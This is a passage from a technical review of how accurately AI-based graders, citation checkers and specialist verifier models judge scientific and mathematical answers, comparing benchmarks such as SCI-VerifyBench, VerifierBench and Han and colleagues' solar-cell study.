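| The system handles context and assumptions correctly | 95.3 | 54.8 | 51.4 |

The two annotators agreed on 90% of their judgments and settled the rest by discussion. SciTrue's lead is much too large for their disagreements to explain. Part of it, however, comes from SciTrue searching only academic papers, while the other two systems also returned blogs and news sites. The test had no reference answers, so it doesn't show how often SciTrue reaches the right verdict on a claim. The annotators checked only whether the verdict followed from SciTrue's own summary.

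### How strict are citation judges?

Leung and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tested whether cheap judges are good enough to train deep-research systems. They took a long report on topics from calculus to beekeeping and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date, swapping cause and effect, or generalising too far. This gave them 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. A judge decided whether each page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts. For example, a calculus textbook is relevant to the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but contradicts it by defining the series as infinite.

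Six models labelled every pair. A person then reviewed all their decisions and settled the 378 out of 1,248 on which they disagreed. By the final labels, 79.3% of the pages were relevant but only 18.4% supported the claim. The reviewer worked from the models' decisions, so the final labels may be biased towards them.

Leung and colleagues then scored eight judges against these labels. F1 scores for factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, so a developer gains little by paying more.

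The judges made different mistakes, though. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the good citations, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18%. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that judges are too strict, and that a system trained with such a judge might learn to hedge too much or cite too little.

The conclusion fits some judges better than others. The published scores imply that GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected about 54 citations and wrongly accepted about 12, while GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected about 21 and wrongly accepted about 71. About 43% of the citations GPT-5.4-mini approved were therefore bad. Three of the eight judges approved more citations than were good according to the final labels, so they made more false acceptances than false rejections. In ordinary use, where more of the citations are good, false rejections would make up a larger share of the mistakes.

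The evidence that judges rarely accept altered claims is also weaker than it looks. A judge may have rejected an altered claim simply because the page never supported the original. The eight judges rejected 86% of the claims with the subtlest alterations and nearly all of those with the most obvious ones. If about 60% of the pairs contained altered claims, roughly 250 did not. Only about 115 pairs passed, so the sources failed to support more than half of the unaltered claims too.

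### Graders with web access at OpenAI

AI companies use similar graders on their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on pre-release tests, describes a grader with web access that looks for major and minor factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. People independently assessed the claims that the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did.

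This is plausible, since people get tired of looking things up. But the 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims each side marked false. If both marked 20% of the claims false, they would agree on 68% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.22. The figure also leaves out any claims that the judge failed to extract.

For a second test, OpenAI used public sets of questions that ask for biographies and other detailed factual answers. Its o3 model listed every relevant factual claim in each answer. Other instances of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web, and marked each claim as true, false or unsure. They also had the original prompt and the full answer, which helps when a claim was listed without one of its conditions. The 75% agreement figure doesn't apply to this procedure.

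More recently, OpenAI has tested its models on conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors. The new model answers the same conversation, and a grader records whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol makes slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeats flagged errors significantly less often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further substantial drop in errors, especially when the model is set to reason little.

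The sections on this test don't describe how the grader works, whether it has web access, or how often it agrees with people. It may be a descendant of the GPT-5 grader, but the 75% can't be assumed to apply to it. Checking for the flagged error is fairly easy because the user has pointed out what to look for, provided that the user was right, whereas checking for any error requires the grader to verify the whole answer.

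Comparisons between models on these conversations may also favour the newest one, because the conversations come from earlier models' failures. For the same reason, OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Users can only flag errors they notice, so mistakes like the one in the vessel answer are probably rare in the test.

### Simulators and databases as sources

No document states the stress in this particular vessel, but a grader can check it with a program that computes the stress from the dimensions and the pressure. *SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses simulators this way for questions about climate, influenza and city traffic. A language model reads the question and the simulator's handbook, then chooses the input values. The simulator runs, and a template turns its output into text that a judge can compare with the answer.

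SimulRAG corrects answers as well as checking them. It generates five answers to a question, splits them into claims and merges the duplicates. Checking every claim would be slow, so it selects claims that are uncertain, which usually means that few of the five answers support them, and within the simulator's range. GPT-4o checks the range by comparing claims with the handbook, because a simulator may return a number even for conditions it was never designed to handle. This check removed 34.5% of claims on climate, 41% on influenza and 50.4% on traffic.

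If the simulation agrees with a selected claim, the claim stays as it is. If the simulation contradicts the claim, the model rewrites it. If the output is inconclusive, the claim keeps its original wording and its low confidence score.

SimulRAG's answers contained 30.4% more distinct true claims than those of the strongest alternative that used the same simulators, and the proportion of claims that were true was 16.3% higher. Checking 45% of the claims raised the F1 score by 14.1 points over checking none, and checking the rest added only 2.2 points. A judge scored the claims that the simulators could settle, and its verdicts matched those of two domain experts 95.8% of the time on a sample of 90 questions.

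But checking only uncertain claims can miss errors that the answers share. If all five answers used pr/(2t) for the vessel, SimulRAG would treat the formula as well established and might not check it. As the first section showed, models often make the same mistake with a familiar formula, so agreement between their answers is weak evidence that they used it correctly.

The reference answers also come from the simulators. One simulator predicts that an influenza season in four American states will peak at about 2,234 hospital cases after 7.3 weeks. An answer that repeats this counts as correct, whatever happens in the actual season. The score therefore measures whether the simulator supports the answer, and this is a good guide to truth only if the simulator is accurate.

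Databases are useful when an answer depends on many records, such as a median over hundreds of papers. A few retrieved passages aren't enough to calculate one, as Han and colleagues found with solar cells. The grader has to check that the database query selects the right records, because a filter on the wrong field returns a precise but irrelevant number.

### Does retrieval make grading reliable?

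The argument for retrieval is that a judge with the right document only has to read it, rather than remember or work out the answer. Five conditions must hold for retrieval to produce a correct verdict. If each condition holds for 95% of the claims that meet the earlier ones, all five hold for only 77% of claims.

There may be no evidence about a new result or an unusual design, and a grader that has to choose between "true" and "false" will then guess. The simplest remedy is to allow a third verdict, like the "unsure" in OpenAI's procedure. If nobody has published a quantity, the grader can calculate it or run a simulation.

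A search can miss the right paper if it is behind a paywall or uses different terms, such as "circumferential stress" instead of "hoop stress". Several differently worded queries help, especially if one is meant to find evidence against the claim. Restricting the search to academic papers keeps out weak sources, but it can also exclude the handbooks and standards that engineers rely on.

The passages must contain enough evidence to decide whether the source supports the claim. An abstract may leave out the conditions of an experiment, and the decisive evidence may be in a graph. In *SciClaimEval*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that even the best model they tested performed well below humans at checking claims against figures. Fetching the full text can provide missing conditions. For figures, the grader should look for the underlying data or ask a person to read the graph.

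The judge has to read the passages correctly. Leung and colleagues found that the labelling models often disagreed about relevance when a page was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. The instructions probably contributed to this, because their question about relevance included whether the page provides supporting information, which is a question about support. Clearer questions should reduce such errors, and a second judge can reveal doubtful cases. A person should decide those cases, because individual labelling models matched the human reviewer on only 43% to 67% of the disputed decisions about support.

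The source also has to be right. If it contains a misprint or has been retracted, even a careful judge will confirm a false claim. Checking a second source helps only if it wasn't copied from the first, and web pages are often copied from each other. For the vessel, repeating the short force-balance derivation from the first section is more reliable.

When one of the first three conditions fails, a well-designed grader can often detect that it lacks evidence and report this. A misread passage or a wrong source produces no such signal, so the grader is likely to return a confident verdict with a citation.

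## Model judges trained for science

To reduce wrong verdicts, several research groups have built judges specifically for scientific answers. These judges differ in what they check and in whether their specialization comes from training data, tools or just instructions.

### Three kinds of specialist judge

An answer-matching judge compares an answer with the reference answer. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained judges of this kind in *xVerify*, as did Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *CompassVerifier* and Zheng and colleagues with SCI-Verifier. The training data contain thousands of examples, each with a question, a reference answer, an answer to judge and the correct verdict. The judges don't solve the problem or look anything up. SCI-Verifier's instructions tell it to treat the reference answer as always correct and to ignore errors in the reasoning. If the reference answer to the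 vessel problem were wrongly 50 MPa, SCI-Verifier would be expected to reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

A step-scoring judge is a process reward model. Some also have tools, like the neuro-symbolic one in "What a unit check shows". Liu and colleagues write that evaluators use step-scoring judges less often because these judges are unstable and expensive. Chen and colleagues write that existing ones were poor at finding errors in long chains of reasoning. Both groups were proposing answer-matching judges instead. They wrote in 2025, so newer step-scoring judges may do better.

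An aspect judge is a general model specialized only by a prompt to check one thing, such as unit conversions.

Many benchmarks simply tell a general model that it is a science grader. *StudyBench* (2026) uses DeepSeek V4 Flash as a fallback for physics and astronomy problems and instructs it to allow for unit conversion, reasonable rounding and equivalent sign conventions. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), each model grades its own answers to science-olympiad problems, which the paper lists as a limitation. Under the grading prompt, which comes from the benchmark FrontierScience-Olympiad, a number counts as correct if it matches the key after rounding to one decimal place. Taken literally, this rule makes the grade depend on the unit, because wall thicknesses of 10 mm and 12 mm differ in millimetres but both round to 0.0 in metres.

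### xVerify and CompassVerifier

xVerify receives a question, a model's full response and the key, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". It first has to find the final answer, which is hard when a long response contains intermediate results or changes of mind. It also has to decide whether this answer is equivalent to the key, allowing for differences in mathematical form, units, symbols and wording.

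To train xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 models to 24 sets of questions. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, using different prompts. People checked the harder mathematics problems and every response on which the two labels differed, and they labelled the whole test set. The team then added variations, such as equivalent forms of mathematical answers and different phrasings of the sentence that states the answer. They used about 43,000 examples to train 14 versions, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

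On the test set, even the smallest version of xVerify was right 96.9% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning (97.0%). Without that reasoning, GPT-4o cost $13.09 for the 6,122 items. This is cheap for one benchmark, but training a model can take millions of verdicts, at about $2,100 per million. The smallest xVerify did worse on mathematics from question sets it hadn't seen, with an F1 score of 80.0, compared with 87.9 for GPT-4o and 90.2 for the 14-billion-parameter xVerify.

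CompassVerifier adds a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that are cut off or repetitive, for refusals, and for faulty questions or answer keys. This is useful because counting a cut-off response as wrong would make the answering model look worse at science than it is.

Liu and colleagues also trained CompassVerifier on harder examples. They collected 1.3 million responses, discarded those on which three small models agreed, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the rest with several prompts. Items with consistent verdicts became training data, and human annotators labelled about 5,000 that remained in dispute. From the annotators' reasons, the team compiled more than 30 error patterns, with the right verdict for each. For example, an answer in a different unit is correct if it matches the answer key after conversion, but an unsimplified formula is wrong if the question asks for the simplest form.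 The team also had DeepSeek-V3 write equivalent versions of formulas and checked these with computer algebra. Training on the error patterns and the extra formulas raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version from 84.0% to 87.5%.

These figures come from VerifierBench, a test set that the same team built from the disputed responses. The largest CompassVerifier was right on 90.8% of it, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1 and 80.8% for the 8-billion-parameter xVerify. Formulas were the hardest type of answer for CompassVerifier, but its F1 score on them was still 71.4, compared with 22.9 for GPT-4.1. VerifierBench leaves out proofs and open-ended questions. It also leaves out numerical answers without a clear tolerance, which are common in engineering.

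Liu and colleagues also trained a small model in mathematics with different graders, rewarding the answers each grader accepted. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the trained model scored 63.1% when the grader was a rule-based program, 81.2% when it was Qwen3-14B, a general model, and 82.2% when it was CompassVerifier-7B. So most of the gain came from replacing rules with a model. Specialist training added only about a point, though CompassVerifier-7B is half the size of Qwen3-14B.

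### SCI-Verifier and its benchmark

Zheng and colleagues built SCI-Verifier and a benchmark, SCI-VerifyBench, which has 500 items each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general question answering, for a total of 2,500. Each item contains a question, a reference answer, an answer to check, and a label for whether the two answers match. In each category, 350 of the answers to check are ordinary model responses and 150 are attempts to rewrite the reference answer in an equivalent form.

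Models wrote the rewrites from instructions for each field. The answer key for one physics problem is 7.16 mm, and its rewrites include 0.00716 m and 7,160 μm. Some of the suggested transformations don't preserve the answer. The instructions for chemical yields give "trace product" as a rewrite of 85%, and those for solvents give "polar protic solvent" for ethanol, which also describes water. This made human checks important. At least two people with a bachelor's degree or higher labelled each item, and the test set contains only items on which they fully agreed.

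Zheng and colleagues trained SCI-Verifier from Qwen3 base models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, using about 14,000 examples, most of them labelled by models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model first learns to imitate short explanations written by larger models, with poor or long-winded ones filtered out. In reinforcement learning, it then writes several explanations and verdicts for each item, and training reinforces responses whose verdict matches the label and that don't run too long. Correct and incorrect answers are equally common at this stage, so the model can't do well by favouring one verdict.

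Combining supervised training with reinforcement learning worked best. Supervised training alone gave fairly good results, but reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model did poorly. Leaving out the written reasoning made the judge much less accurate, while training it to imitate longer explanations made its output longer but no better.

This table gives the percentage of right verdicts on SCI-VerifyBench:

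| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 86.28 |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 86.2 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 90.8 | 89.4 | 85.40 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 84.92 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 78.8 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 81.16 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 77.4 | 67.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 78.00 |
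| xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 75.16 |

SCI-Verifier-8B beat GPT-5 overall by 34 items out of 2,500, which could be due to chance. Physics was the hardest field for every judge in the table. Even SCI-Verifier-8B got one physics item in five wrong, and xVerify-8B did little better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low scores in physics and mathematics to transformations such as factoring and Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a polynomial.

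In chemistry, SCI-Verifier-8B is more than seven points behind GPT-5, and the openly available GPT-oss-120B beats both versions of SCI-Verifier, although Zheng and colleagues write that SCI-Verifier outperforms open-source models in every field.

### How the choice of test items affects the scores

Zheng and colleagues made the benchmark difficult by choosing items on which five models disagreed. At least one of the five was wrong on each item, so their average accuracy can't exceed 80% if they give the same verdicts in the test. They averaged 76%. CompassVerifier-32B was one of the five, but GPT-5 and SCI-Verifier weren't used in the selection, so the limit doesn't apply to them. Part of SCI-Verifier's lead over CompassVerifier-32B therefore comes from how the test was built.

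CompassVerifier benefits from the same effect on VerifierBench. Qwen2.5-7B was one of the three small models whose disagreement decided which responses to keep, and it judged only 57.9% of the finished test correctly. CompassVerifier-7B, which Liu and colleagues trained from a Qwen2.5 model, reached 87.5%. Specialist training probably explains much of this gap, but not all of it.

SCI-Verifier also has an advantage over GPT-5 because its training data came from the same process as the test data. The training and test items don't overlap, but they share question sources, answering models and rewriting instructions. Training could therefore teach SCI-Verifier the benchmark's standard of equivalence, such as whether a polynomial approximation matches the exact function. On the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics, GPT-5 scored below 50%, while SCI-Verifier scored much higher. A score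 that low on a two-way choice suggests that GPT-5 used a different standard of equivalence from the annotators. The score may also be low because Zheng and colleagues prioritized items on which models contradicted the annotators.

Tests from other groups are fairer to GPT-5. On VerifyBench-Hard, which has 1,000 difficult items, SCI-Verifier-8B was right on 90.3%, GPT-5 on 90.4% and CompassVerifier-32B on 88.3%. On VerifierBench, SCI-Verifier-8B was right on 93.0%, GPT-5 on 91.8% and CompassVerifier-32B on 89.9%. So an 8-billion-parameter judge can match GPT-5 at comparing answers with a key, but its advantage over the other judges is smaller on these tests than on SCI-VerifyBench.

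The general models in these comparisons date from 2025, and OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5, so the results don't show whether SCI-Verifier still matches the best general models. Claude Opus 5 agreed closely with experts on QFT-Bench, but this doesn't answer the question either, because the agreement was measured on a random sample of responses rather than items chosen for their difficulty.

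### Separate judges for units, mathematics and logic

In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) tested whether several narrow judges can work together without an answer key. They made 20 judges by giving each of ten prompts to two cheap models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Four of the prompts cover a single aspect: mathematical correctness, logical soundness, factual correctness or unit conversions. The other six cover general correctness but prescribe a method of checking, such as looking for common mistakes. A model answers the same question 16 times, each judge approves or rejects each answer, and the system picks the answer with the most approvals.

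The judges raised the average accuracy of four commercial models from 63.7% to 72.0% on competition mathematics. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, it rose from 44.8% to 50.0%. But choosing among 16 answers usually helps even with a simpler method, so Lifshitz and colleagues also compared different ways of choosing. These are the averages over all eight answering models in the study:

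| How the system chose among 16 answers | Competition mathematics (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals from the judges | 62.1 | 44.3 |
| Highest score from a trained reward model | 59.6 | 44.3 |
| Most common answer | 59.0 | 42.0 |

The judges' advantage on mathematics was about three points, but on the science questions they tied with the reward model, a single 8-billion-parameter model that scores whole answers. They also required many more calls. Seven of the 20 judges assessed each answer on GPQA, so choosing among 16 answers took 112 verdicts per question.

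Lifshitz and colleagues chose the judges for each subject by testing them on a separate set of questions. Using all 20 judges instead lowered the average accuracy of the four commercial models by 1.5 points on GPQA and 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of questions. Replacing the chosen judges with repeated calls to the best one lowered accuracy by 1.5 and 1.2 points. These differences are small for tests with 100 and 300 questions. The comparisons also can't show whether dividing the work by aspect helps, because the chosen groups mix narrow prompts, general prompts and two different models.

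The choice of judges is a reason for doubt, because a judge's official task seems to be a poor guide to where it helps. For competition mathematics, the selection left out both judges of mathematical correctness but kept one of the unit judges. For Python programming, it kept both unit judges. Units hardly matter in either subject.

Lifshitz and colleagues also give an example in which a unit judge approved a wrong solution to a mathematics problem because the problem had no units to convert. The system gives such approvals the same weight as any other. The obvious remedy is to let a judge answer "not applicable".

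Majority voting would also be risky for the vessel answer. A unit judge and a judge that only checks the calculation should both approve 50 MPa. If a third judge detected that the formula gives the wrong stress, the other two would outvote it. Letting any judge veto an answer would solve this but create more false rejections. If seven judges each wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers independently, together they would veto about 30% of correct answers. Reporting each verdict separately is more useful, because a reader can then see that the unit is right but the formula is wrong.

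### When specialist training is worthwhile

One argument for a specialist judge is that a small model is cheap to run and a group can use it on its own computers. Cost also depends on output length. xVerify returns a single token, while SCI-Verifier-8B writes about 490 tokens per verdict on its own benchmark.

Specialist judges can also be less sensitive to how the prompt is worded. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their own prompt with a version of xVerify's, SCI-Verifier-8B's accuracy on SCI-VerifyBench fell by only 0.8 points, while GPT-oss-20B's rose from 70.3% to 78.1%. They don't report this comparison for GPT-5, so a different prompt might have removed its 1.4-point deficit. But Liu and colleagues found that one specialist, xVerify, couldn't follow the prompt that comes with VerifyBench, though another, CompassVerifier, could.

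Training can also teach a judge a field's conventions, such as the different ways to write the same molecule. But if users want a different convention, editing a general judge's prompt is easier than retraining a specialized one.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) argues that small general models grade well enough once they have a rubric. Lin's rubrics contain the official answer and, where the examiners published them, marking criteria with defined levels. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times.

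Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna more reasoning effort raised its answers' marks by 14 percentage points. More effort in grading changed a judge's average mark by less than one point. The more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same marks as the cheap ones.

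Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. The official answer mattered far more than the detailed criteria. Lin measured agreement between judges with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the judges are interchangeable and 0 if the score depends only on who graded. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and average marks rose by 7 percentage points. The judges could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, where they could work out the answer themselves.

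The study has important limits for science. No human marked the answers, so it measures consistency more than accuracy. The judges did give blank answers zero and official answers nearly full marks, but these are the easiest cases. The rubric experiment had 12 questions, with one in chemistry, one in mathematics and most of the others in geography, civics and languages. Claude Sonnet 5 is also a capable model, "small" only in relative terms, and the study doesn't show that a model the size of SCI-Verifier could apply these rubrics.

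Similar average marks can also hide large disagreements about individual answers. In the fusion-physics evaluation, *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, three general models served as judges, and all ranked the same three models highest. But Mistral Medium 3.5 gave one answer 100 points, while the other two judges gave it 40 because they had found a critical physics error. The evaluation used the median of the three scores, so the mistaken 100 had no effect. A reader who relies on only one judge could be misled by such a mistake.

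Lin's conclusion seems to conflict with SCI-VerifyBench, where the judges' accuracy ranges from 70% to 86% even though they all have the key. The difference probably comes from the items. Lin used ordinary exam questions, while Zheng and colleagues looked for answers that are hard to match with the key. Such answers may be fairly rare. Liu and colleagues sent only about 5,000 of their 1.3 million responses to human annotators, although some of the others had been removed as duplicates or because their questions were unsuitable.

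A cheap general judge is therefore probably enough when the answer key is reliable, the question fixes the form and units of the answer, and the aim is to compare average scores. Training a specialist judge is more worthwhile when a group needs millions of verdicts or when correct answers can take many forms, as formulas do. The group should still test the judge on its own field, since SCI-Verifier's results are much weaker in chemistry than in biology.

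A judge trained to match answers against a key can't be used without one, but a rubric can still help a general judge. In the pressure vessel example, even a cheap judge could reject pr/(2t) if the rubric included the line "the answer must use the hoop stress, which is the larger of the two." But an engineer would have to write that line first, and people who ask a chatbot a new question rarely have a rubric.

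## How graders err with and without an answer key

Han and colleagues tested judges with and without an answer key on questions about perovskite solar cells. With the key, the best judge got almost every verdict right. When it saw only the question and the answer, nearly four in ten of the answers it approved were wrong.

### Questions with computed answers

Han and colleagues generated the 755 questions from templates and computed the answers from a database of device records. Some questions ask for a value from a single paper. Others ask for a maximum, a count, a list, a median over many papers, a comparison of two materials or a trend over several years.

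Six systems, all using the language model Qwen3-14B, answered every question, which gave 4,530 answers. One system worked from memory alone, four retrieved passages from papers in different ways, and the sixth could also query the database in SQL. A program compared each answer with the key, allowing an error of 1% for a value from a single paper and 5% for a median. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct.

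Three judges then graded the answers: Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. Each judge graded with the key and the tolerance, with up to eight retrieved passages (plus the SQL queries and their results for the sixth system), and with neither.

| Judge | What the judge had | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Cohen's kappa | Reported accuracy (%) |
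|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.982 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9 | 33.2 | 0.576 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 11.1 | 30.7 | 0.557 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 10.3 | 16.6 | 0.673 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1 | 40.9 | 0.226 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 45.7 | 41.1 | 0.087 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 17.0 | 7.3 | 0.621 | 32.5 |
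| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6 | 44.5 | 0.248 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 58.0 | 22.4 | 0.112 | 62.1 |

The retrieved passages made so little difference for Opus that it could be chance. They helped the small judges more, but those judges were still unreliable. Even with the key, Qwen3-14B accepted one in ten wrong answers, so comparing an answer with a key isn't trivial for a small model.

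### Why eight passages can't settle a median

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a question asks for the median efficiency of one type of cell over 300 papers. The true median is 17%, and the efficiencies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A 5% tolerance accepts any answer between 16.15% and 17.85%. If the judge had the efficiencies from eight papers picked at random, their median would fall in that range only about half the time, so the judge couldn't tell a correct answer of 17% from a wrong one of 18.5%. Real retrieval is probably worse than a random sample, because it picks the passages that most resemble the question.

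Comparisons and trends are harder still because they require two or more medians. On these questions, Opus's kappa was at most 0.09 without the key, which is close to chance. With the key, it was 0.90 for comparisons and 0.92 for trends.

### Errors that cancel in the average

With retrieved passages, Opus put the systems' average accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. But it rejected about 307 of the 924 correct answers and accepted about 321 of the 3,606 wrong ones. These errors nearly cancelled because wrong answers were about four times as common as correct ones. If half the answers had been correct and the error rates were the same, Opus would have reported an accuracy of 38% when the true figure was 50%. A judge that gives the right average for a weak model can therefore badly underrate a strong one.

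Han and colleagues also checked whether each judge ranked the six systems correctly. They used Kendall's τ, which compares the order of each of the 15 pairs of systems and is 1 if all pairs are in the right order. Opus got every pair right with the key, one pair wrong with the passages (τ = 0.87) and two wrong with neither (τ = 0.73). Without the key or the passages, Qwen3-14B got seven pairs wrong and Qwen3-8B six, little better than a random order.

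Both small judges gave first place to the system that answered from memory, although it was the worst of the six and got only 4.2% of the questions right. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%, so their estimates of its accuracy must have been at least 65% and 87%, respectively. The study doesn't isolate the cause, but one possibility is that Qwen3-14B was grading its own answers, and a judge with the same memory as the answering model tends to accept the same false numbers.

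The study covers only one field, and many of its template questions ask for statistics over large collections of papers, where a key helps most. One fairly weak model wrote all the answers, so error rates for a stronger model's answers could differ a lot. Opus graded in batches of 10 or 25, and most batches held answers from a single system, so it may have noticed patterns that a judge of single answers would miss. When Opus graded 300 answers again, at least 97% of its verdicts stayed the same under each condition, but this doesn't show how it would grade one answer at a time. Even so, the drop in kappa from 0.98 to 0.56 is probably too large for the batching to explain. The questions, answers and verdicts aren't public, so nobody else can check them.

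### Judges that find the error and still give the marks

A grader that gives partial credit also has to decide how many marks to deduct for an error. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RealMath-Eval* on 224 answers that high-school students wrote to 14 mathematics exam problems. Each of four judges received the problem, a reference solution with marks for each step, and the student's answer. Experts had marked the same answers, and a second person re-marked 50 of them. The judges also graded 224 answers that language models had written to the same problems.

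| Marker | Same mark as the expert, student answers (%) | Off by 2 or more marks, student answers (%) | Off by 2 or more marks, model answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person (50 answers) | 82.0 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9 | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7 | 28.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 41.1 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 | 48.7 | 43.4 |

A vague rubric can't explain the judges' errors, because two people using it never differed by as much as two marks.

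Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two marks. In 26 of them, it differed from the expert on how severely to penalise a mistake. For example, one student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini classed this as a major error but gave credit for later steps that followed from the wrong function. It awarded 11 marks out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. Another student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before declaring it geometric, and then left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both faults but awarded 10 marks, while the expert awarded 5.

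Gemini's marks are understandable, since many examiners give credit for sound work that follows from an earlier mistake. Under the same policy, the vessel answer would get most of its marks for steps that follow from the wrong formula. This policy may be fair for homework, but it is wrong for deciding whether a vessel is safe.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to grading chatbots. All four judges did better on model-written answers, though even the best was off by two or more marks on about one in eight. Mao and colleagues suggest that models' mistakes are more predictable than students' and therefore easier to assess. Messy writing doesn't seem to be the main reason the judges did worse on student answers. When the researchers rewrote 72 badly graded student answers in a standard style, Gemini was still off by at least two marks on 89% of them. The study used only 14 problems,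 all in mathematics, so the size of the gap in other subjects is uncertain.

### Exam questions, essays and plots

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared five language model judges (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) with human markers at Durham University. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the exam and textbook questions, while the essays and plots included students' work. The judges gave marks without written reasoning, so the results may understate what they can do.

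This table gives the results for the average of the five judges' marks. The rank correlation is Spearman's.

| Work | What the judges had | Average error (% of available marks) | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam questions | No solution | 21.6 | 0.696 |
| 1,151 school and textbook questions | No solution | 12.7 | 0.849 |
| The same questions | Correct solution | 8.3 | 0.885 |
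| The same questions | Deliberately wrong solution | 31.6 | 0.772 |
| 55 scripts of five short essays | No guidance | 13.4 | 0.088 |
| The same essays | Guidance and five marked scripts | 3.2 | 0.034 |

The judges' marks for essays had the smallest average error in the table, but their ranking of the essays was the worst. The judges learned from the marked examples which marks people usually give, but not which essays were better. The poor ranking doesn't prove that the judges can't assess essays, because the five human markers hardly agreed on a ranking either. The average correlation between markers was 0.054, so there was no stable order to match.

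The three judges that could read images had rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.91 on 1,400 plots from a laboratory course. People and models can both check features of a plot such as labelled axes and sensible scales.

Yeadon and colleagues also found textbook and school questions on which all five judges contradicted the human markers. When the judges had no solution, they gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer included the weight of the water but not the pressure of the atmosphere above it, so it gave 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million. When the judges had the correct solution, there were only two such cases.

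The solution didn't help with the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. Nine fully correct answers received zero from all five judges without the solution, and 12 did with it. In one case the judges rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook answer is 9.4. A key gives the right answer but not how far another answer may differ from it, so Han and colleagues also supplied a tolerance.

### Knowledge, reading or scoring policy?

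A grader can err because it lacks information, misreads the information it has, or applies a different marking policy from the one its user wants. A simple test is to add information and see which errors disappear.

In Han and colleagues' results for the SQL system, Opus accepted 46.6% of the system's wrong answers when it saw only the question and the answer, 26.0% when it also saw the queries and their results, and 0.8% when it had the key. So some of Opus's errors came from not seeing how the system had got its number. From the queries, Opus noticed some faults, such as an average in place of a median, or a filter that mixed two kinds of tin cell. It probably misread some of the other queries, but others may have looked correct to anyone who didn't know exactly what the question meant.

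On questions about a single paper, Opus accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers without passages and 30.0% with them, even though one paper should be enough to settle the matter. A solar-cell paper, for example, reports efficiencies for its best cell and for comparison cells, so an answer can quote a real number from the paper and still be wrong. As before, a judge with the right passage may misread which cell the number belongs to, or the passage may leave that out, in which case reading more carefully won't help.

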